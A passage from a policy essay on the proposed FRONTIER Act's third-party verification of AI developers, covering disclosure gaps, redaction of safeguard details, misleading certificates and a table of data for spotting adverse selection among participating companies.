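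AI products also change much faster than chemical plants. Ball notes that developers update their models almost weekly. A chemical plant that replaces a toxic solvent usually keeps the benefit for years, but an AI developer may have to retest its safeguards for each new model. A yearly audit could therefore certify a company based mainly on models it no longer sells. To deal with this, the FRONTIER Act requires an IVO to report within seven days if it concludes that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds.

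### What outsiders can miss

AI has no equivalent of the Toxics Release Inventory, and the reports required by the FRONTIER Act would fill only part of that gap. A very large developer would have to publish a summary of each regular IVO assessment and a redacted copy of the report. The report would have to describe any important limits on what the IVO could examine, which would help readers judge how far to trust the findings.

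But the duty to publish covers only the regular assessments. When an IVO withdraws a favorable finding, its supplemental report would go to the government and the developer, and the bill doesn't require anyone to tell the public. Customers could go on relying on the old report for months.

Even the regular reports could leave out important information, because the bill lets developers redact details of their "risk-prevention mechanisms," which could include how they monitor their models. There is good reason to allow this, since such details could help an attacker. The government could see the full report and challenge excessive redactions, but customers and researchers would have to rely on the government's judgment.

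A certificate based on results could also mislead outsiders. A developer whose risk is low only because its models aren't yet very capable could pass with poor safeguards, then become dangerous when it releases a more capable model. A careless developer a year behind the leaders might even get a better result than a careful one at the frontier. A certificate would be more informative if it stated how much of the safety came from the developer's precautions.

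### Data that would reveal adverse selection early

Researchers can find out which developers are joining without waiting for a disaster. The most useful data would cover every eligible developer, including those that decline to join, and would start before certification opens.

| What to collect | What would suggest adverse selection |
|---|---|
| Results of the same outside safety tests at every developer | Joiners did worse beforehand than decliners with similarly capable models |
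| Incidents and near misses, along with how thoroughly each developer searched for them | Joiners had more for the same amount of searching |
| Lawsuits and insurance costs before joining | Joiners faced more claims than decliners of similar size with similar products |
| Applications, rejections and departures | Developers with good test results stay out or leave |
| Which verifier each developer hires, and any later changes | Developers with poor results choose the same verifier, or switch after a critical report |
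| Problems each verifier finds | A verifier finds few problems at developers where outside tests find many |

The lawsuit data need the most careful interpretation, because rich companies attract more claims even when they are careful.

The FRONTIER Act would provide some of these data. The government would publish a list of large developers and receive reports of serious safety incidents within 72 hours. But the public would see only anonymous totals, once a year starting in 2028, so outside researchers couldn't connect an incident with a developer or its IVO. GAO would also report every year on how many IVOs there are and how independent they are from the industry. With access to the full assessments, it could check whether weaker developers were choosing more lenient IVOs.

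Tests run before certification opens would be the most valuable, because nobody has such a baseline for the White House commitments. With those tests, researchers could compare joiners with decliners as soon as the first member list was published.
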